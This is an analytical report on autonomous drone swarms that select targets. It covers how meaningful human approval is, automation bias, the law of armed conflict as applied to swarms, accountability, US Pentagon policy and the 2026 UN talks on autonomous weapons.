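A small American test on 8 January 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell what the human did. One lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. These statements could both be true if the operator chose the tanks and the drone then located them. But if the drone proposed the targets and the operator only agreed, the human role was much smaller.

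The main achievement of the British, American and Australian swarm experiment of 2026 was a system that let the three countries' swarms share data, but the experiment also covered rules set in advance for what a swarm may and may not do. The British Army compares these rules to a soldier's orders, because a swarm needs them before it acts. Getting the three countries to agree on them was a key part of the work. Agreement matters more once the swarms share data, because without it a British drone's report could lead to an attack that American rules permit but British commanders would not have allowed.

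The experiment began with two weeks of preparation, and in the third and final week the countries took turns flying missions near Copehill Down in England. The army's account gives no figures for workload or for errors that people caught. A swarm is also only partly comparable to a soldier, because a soldier can recognise that something is wrong in a situation their orders don't cover, such as a school bus on a road marked as military, while a swarm can detect the problem only if its designers gave it a way to.

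### Whether human approval is more than a formality

Supporters and critics of human approval can both cite real cases. Supporters argue that a person can notice what the software has missed and take responsibility for the decision. Critics reply that people approve by habit when requests come quickly and in large numbers.

Stanislav Petrov dismissed the false missile warning in 1983, and the weapons officer spared the church in Serbia in 1999. Both had information that contradicted the original label. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 lacked the wider picture of air traffic, had trained to trust the system, and accepted its label.

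Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's advice too readily. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

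Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task in 2024. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little more relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course that teaches operators what the software can do, but not how it fails, might therefore make them worse at reviewing its decisions. The experiment did not test trained soldiers under fire, so it is uncertain how strong the effect would be in a swarm's control room.

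The most serious wartime allegation about human review involves lists of people rather than a swarm. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined targets independently. If the officers' account is right, human approval of each target involved very little judgment.

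Records of approvals don't show how carefully a person checked each target. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who studies every proposal and spots 80 per cent of the errors approves 20 wrong targets. A tired reviewer who studies only a quarter of the proposals, with the same accuracy, and approves the rest unread lets 80 through. In both cases, the log records 1,000 human decisions. Because nine proposals in ten are right, the tired reviewer also gets little warning of the errors.

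A military could test how well people catch a swarm's mistakes by adapting a method from airport security, where software sometimes adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a harmless bag and records whether the screener notices. The military could put known false targets into training exercises and count how many its reviewers reject at 5, 20 or 40 proposals a minute. The results would be much better evidence of human control than the presence of a person at the screen, and they would also help show whether a system meets rules that require human judgment.

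The simplest way to keep approval meaningful is to make the swarm wait. If a proposal takes ten seconds to review, the software could send each reviewer no more than six a minute. The delay may do little harm when the target is a parked launcher. But if ten attack drones are 1 kilometre away and approaching at 20 metres a second, the defenders have only 50 seconds, or five for each drone. In that case, a narrow limit set in advance, such as permission to shoot only at small drones flying towards the base, gives people more control than ten hurried approvals. This argument is much weaker for attacks on vehicles and people on the ground, because there is often time for another look and the software is more likely to be wrong.

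## What law and policy require of a swarm that selects targets

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whether a person approves it or software starts it within limits set in advance. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states are parties, including Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are not. Customary law, which states follow because they accept it as binding, still requires those six to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. But they can dispute details of the treaty, such as what an attacker must do when in doubt.

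### What a hostile label leaves out

Distinction means attackers may aim only at enemy fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that time. A tank normally meets this test wherever it stands. A house meets it while a machine-gun crew is firing from the windows, and usually stops meeting it when the crew leaves, although it looks the same from the air.

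A label can therefore be correct without settling whether an attack is lawful:

| Correct label | What the label leaves out | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier | He is unconscious from a wound | Nobody may attack him |
| Enemy army truck | It is marked as an ambulance and carries only the wounded | The law protects it |
| Armed man | He is a farmer guarding his animals | He is a civilian |
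| Civilian house | Enemy gunners are firing from it | It may be a lawful target |
| Enemy rocket launcher | Fifty people are sheltering beside it | The civilian harm may make an attack unlawful |

Distinction doesn't protect the attacker's own soldiers, so orders and identification procedures have to do that.

The Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. A similar rule covers houses, schools and other objects that normally have a civilian use. Neither rule sets a numerical threshold for doubt. When Britain joined, it declared that the presumption about people applies only where substantial doubt remains and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect troops. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual previously stated that customary law contained no such presumption. Since a revision in July 2023, it has directed commanders to presume that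 people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

A swarm's initial estimate of how likely a person is to be hostile can undermine the presumption of civilian status. The same alert on the same image makes a person look far more likely to be hostile in a town that most civilians have left, because fighters make up a larger share of the people still there. Commanders may take the surroundings into account, but software that treats staying at home as evidence of being a fighter comes close to reversing the presumption.

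Planners must also do everything feasible to verify a target, and a swarm may make more checks feasible. A missile in flight can't go back for another look, but a swarm could send an idle drone to view the target from the other side. A drone 500 metres away, flying at 20 metres a second, would get there in 25 seconds. If the target is a parked truck, it would be hard to argue that the extra look wasn't feasible.

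### Surrender, wounds and the duty to cancel

The Protocol protects people who clearly show they want to surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they don't keep fighting or try to escape. The protection applies if the attacker recognises their condition or should recognise it in the circumstances. Designers who gave a machine no means of recognising surrender could hardly use that omission as an excuse.

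Coordination creates a particular danger for the wounded. If a swarm sends two drones against one soldier and the first badly injures him, he may change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds, so the second drone needs to check his condition before it attacks. Similarly, if one drone detects raised hands, that information has to reach any drone already diving at the same person.

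An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. With a crewed aircraft, it is fairly clear who has to notice this. In a swarm, a drone's camera may record children getting out of a vehicle while no person is watching and no software has a category for what they are doing. It is debatable whether the danger has then become "apparent" to anyone. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, written for an EU research consortium, argued that delayed messages, limited bandwidth and simple sensors make this last-minute assessment harder with a swarm than with a single drone.

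Verbruggen concluded that some control after launch is necessary. That conflicts with letting a drone keep choosing targets after it has lost contact, unless its software can detect the relevant changes and stop. Verbruggen also warned that drones shot down with live explosives aboard could kill civilians later. This risk fits better under precautions and the separate rules on clearing unexploded weapons than under distinction, where she placed it, because nobody has aimed the wreck at anyone. Her concern is sound, particularly for swarms whose designers expect to lose many drones.

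### Control over the group as a whole

The other main early study of human control over swarms is *Swarm Robotics* (2020), by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. They argued that human control has to move from individual robots to the swarm as a whole, because nobody can steer each member directly. They rejected the view that coordination between machines inevitably ends human control. Their argument for moving control to the whole swarm is too sweeping for groups as small as the three-drone teams in Ukraine, but it is convincing for a swarm of a hundred.

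They also said that a swarm that receives only a goal and works out the rest copes better with losses than one with a central controller, but is harder to predict. In the 2016 Perdix test, according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the US Air Force at first wanted a flight plan for each of the 103 drones. Because the drones chose their own paths, planners had to think in terms of "a box" of airspace instead. The commander of an armed swarm would have to consider everyone who might be inside the box.

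In 2019, states agreed on 11 guiding principles for autonomous weapons, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli applied to swarms. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully, and responsibility can't pass to a machine. But the principles don't settle how much human control is enough. Some states wanted direct control at all times, while others thought it sufficient for people to design the system and set its limits. The disagreement continued in September 2026, when Türkiye stated, according to a UN transcript, that references to human control and judgment in the expert group's report created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

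Parties to the Protocol must also review new weapons for compliance with the law. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recommended starting the review while a swarm is still under study. Verbruggen found that many states lacked adequate procedures and that it was unclear whether every partner in a joint European project carried out its own review. She also pointed out that verifying each unit does not verify the behaviour of the group. Software updates make review harder. In the allied trial where engineers retrained recognition models during a flight, the drones landed with slightly different software from what they had at takeoff. A legal review would need to cover the process and limits for such changes as well as the original model.

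Verbruggen expected operational military swarms to be a few decades away. Within six years, Ukrainian units were using small groups of drones that chose which drone would strike, so these legal questions arose much sooner than she expected.

### One attack or many strikes

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no fixed ratio between the two, and the commander must weigh them before the attack, using the information available then. When a swarm carries out several strikes together, the judgment can depend on whether the commander weighs each strike separately or all of them together.

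Suppose a commander must destroy four launchers before aircraft can use an air route, and expects each strike to kill one civilian. The first strike alone would kill a civilian without opening the route. If the four strikes are judged as one attack, the four expected deaths are weighed against opening the route, which might be a large enough advantage to make the attack lawful.

Assessing each strike separately can also miss the harm that several strikes cause together. Suppose three power lines supply both a military headquarters and a hospital, and any one of them can keep the hospital running. Three drones each plan to cut a different line. Each drone's software correctly calculates that its own strike would leave the hospital with power, but the three strikes together would cut that power off.

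Britain, France, Germany and several other states declared when they joined the Protocol that military advantage means the advantage from the attack as a whole. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary likewise says that a concerted attack in several places should be judged as a whole. The Protocol limits this approach by forbidding bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as one target.

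The better view is therefore that commanders should weigh total harm against total advantage for an attack they planned as one operation, but still justify each strike within it. If a fifth drone would destroy an empty shed and probably kill a family next door, the value of destroying the four launchers can't justify that strike. The duty to minimise civilian harm requires the commander to leave it out of the attack.

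This balance can change during the attack. If the enemy shoots down two of the four drones, the other two can still kill two civilians but can no longer open the route. The remaining strikes should then stop, unless destroying two launchers is alone worth that harm. But after a break in the network, the surviving drones may not receive information about the losses. A planner could require confirmation from all four drones shortly before the strikes and cancel the attack if any confirmation is missing. The enemy could then save the launchers by jamming the messages, but the swarm would not kill civilians for an advantage it could no longer achieve.

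A mission that lasts for hours and adds new targets is harder to treat as one attack, because nobody assessed that combination of targets beforehand. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that someone operating an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Without that information, a commander can meaningfully judge proportionality only if the area, targets and time are limited enough to predict the likely harm.

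### Who answers for a joint decision

The duties to verify targets and take precautions fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack. A commander who launches a swarm has made such a decision, even without knowing about the particular truck carrying irrigation pipes that four of its drones attack. It may be impossible to trace the choice of that truck to one machine, because one drone supplied the label, others repeated it, and an auction selected the attackers.

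The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. It is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, so it can't excuse an unlawful attack by showing that its soldiers let software choose the target. But an honest mistake made after proper precautions may not be unlawful, in which case the state isn't responsible under the law of armed conflict.

Criminal guilt is much harder to establish, because it generally requires a person to have acted with intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. In the truck case, investigators would need to ask what each person knew:

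- Did the commander know that the software confused farm vehicles with launchers, or authorise a much wider area than the tests supported?
- Did an operator see the pipes in the picture and approve the attack anyway?
- Did testers or engineers conceal a known fault?

If the answer to all of these is no, a driver may have been killed without anyone being guilty of a crime. This can also happen when a human crew makes a mistake, but it could happen more often with a swarm, because many people each make a small contribution and none of them sees the whole attack. After the first such incident, a commander who learns of the fault and launches the same swarm on similar roads the next day can no longer claim ignorance.

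Verbruggen insisted that people must remain accountable, but questioned whether it was fair to blame an operator who struggles to fully control the weapon. One answer is to match responsibility to what each person could decide. Someone who had five seconds to veto an attack shouldn't be blamed for a flaw that the procurement office accepted.

Investigators would also need a log of every message, with its source and time. As in identity fusion, the log can show that four apparent sightings came from one camera. The attacking drones may have destroyed their logs when they exploded, so others would have to hold copies. If allied swarms share data, the logs also need to show which country's drone supplied the label and which country's commander permitted the strike.

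### The American directive

The main US policy is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It does not require a person to approve every target. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Systems must also keep to a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and stop or ask for new instructions if they can't.

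The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This category is hard to apply to a swarm. If an operator selects three particular tanks and the drones decide which attacks which, the system probably counts as semi-autonomous. If the operator draws a box and tells the drones to attack any tank inside it, the drones are selecting the targets. A contractor could describe both as attacks on a group chosen by a person. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update.

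Policy began to shift in April 2026, when the Pentagon approved a revised targeting manual without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says that the manual describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, and that it suggests the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". An official there replied that the Pentagon's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human was always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official described current practice and the manual describes a possible future.

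In early June President Trump ordered an update of the directive. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, gives a 90-day deadline, which passed in early September. No replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 wording remains the best available guide. Because the phrase "appropriate levels" sets no minimum, a future version could keep it and still allow much less human involvement.

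### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that 40 countries favoured new law at the 2021 review conference, and that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that more than 120 countries supported negotiating a treaty by May 2025.

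The Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, agreed to spend two years elaborating an instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations before the conference began. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

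This is a modest step beyond the previous mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). Governments now have to work on the instrument itself, and the expert group can recommend making it a binding protocol. But decisions still require consensus, so the states that rejected a treaty in November can block one in 2028.

Russia and the United States opposed binding rules in different ways. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Antena 3's Romanian account of a Guardian report, cites diplomats who said that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. The article also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as preferring a non-binding agreement, but elsewhere it describes European and NATO states as supportive of a new protocol or open to one, so their exact positions are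 uncertain. Türkiye's position is clearer because its September statement rejected using the expert group's work as a basis for binding law.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews reports that the ICRC reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee vote the month before. States that object to a binding protocol can still vote for that general call, which helps explain why it drew many more states than the 100 or so that backed binding rules in Geneva.

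### Limits that would constrain a swarm

A limit on autonomous weapons needs a definition that covers machines working together. Otherwise, a manufacturer could have one drone identify a target and another attack it, then claim that neither drone did both. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, avoids this by describing an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components, so a whole swarm could count as one system. States agreed on a final text in September 2026, and its wording may differ.

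For any binding treaty, ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. It has also proposed limits on time, area and scale since 2021, together with human supervision and the ability to step in. Their effects on a swarm would differ:

| Proposed limit | What it would change | What could still go wrong |
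|---|---|---|
| No direct targeting of people | Drones could not choose which soldiers in a trench to attack | An attack on a vehicle can kill people nearby |
| Only military objectives by nature | Drones could not choose a house or civilian truck because of how someone is using it | Software may mistake the civilian truck for a launcher |
| Area | Commanders could keep the swarm away from towns | Civilians may enter the area |
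| Duration | The permission to attack would lapse | A large swarm can find many targets in a short time |
| Scale | One permission would allow only a fixed number of attacks | Separated groups may each use the full allowance |
| Human intervention | A person would need a working way to stop the attack | Jamming may block the order |

The time limit is a weaker safeguard for a swarm than for one drone. If a drone's software mistakes a harmless vehicle for a target once in every five hours of searching, on average, one drone will probably make no such mistake during a 30-minute permission, but sixty drones searching separate ground would make six on average. A limit on the number of attacks addresses this more directly, and it still holds when the network breaks if each drone has its own allowance.

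The limit on targets would probably have the greatest effect on current practice. In one account of Ukraine's trench attacks, an operator marks an area and the drones decide when and how to strike. If the drones select the soldiers there as targets, the ICRC's ban would cover the attack. An operator who chose a particular trench and checked who was in it would have a stronger case that a person had selected the target.

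### The military case against binding rules

Armed forces object that requiring human approval for each shot takes time, which could get a base's defenders killed when dozens of drones attack. If a swarm must stop whenever its link fails, the enemy can protect itself with a jammer. Armed forces also fear that their opponents would cheat, because a drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly turn one into the other. Some states add that existing law already prohibits the attacks worth prohibiting, and that better sensors and software might spare civilians whom a frightened soldier would hit.

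The argument from speed is strong for defence against missiles and drones. But much of the ICRC's proposal would not restrict that defence, because an incoming missile is a military objective by nature and has nobody aboard.

Jamming creates a more serious conflict, because a rule that guarantees human intervention puts a swarm at a military disadvantage when its communications are cut. Governments could reduce this disadvantage by letting a disconnected drone finish an attack that a person had already approved, but not choose a new target. An enemy could still stop the search for new targets by jamming the swarm, so states that expect heavy jamming have reason to resist the rule.

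Limits on a swarm would also be difficult to verify, though states already accept rules on conduct that nobody can check by inspecting a weapon, such as the ban on shooting prisoners. Investigators could look for violations afterwards in logs, captured drones and patterns of attacks, but this would do little to protect a state against an opponent who switches off the limits on the first day of a war.

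Supporters of a treaty could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating outside the Convention, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither ban. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, the treaty could still influence allies, manufacturers and public opinion, but it would not bind three of the states most likely to use armed swarms.
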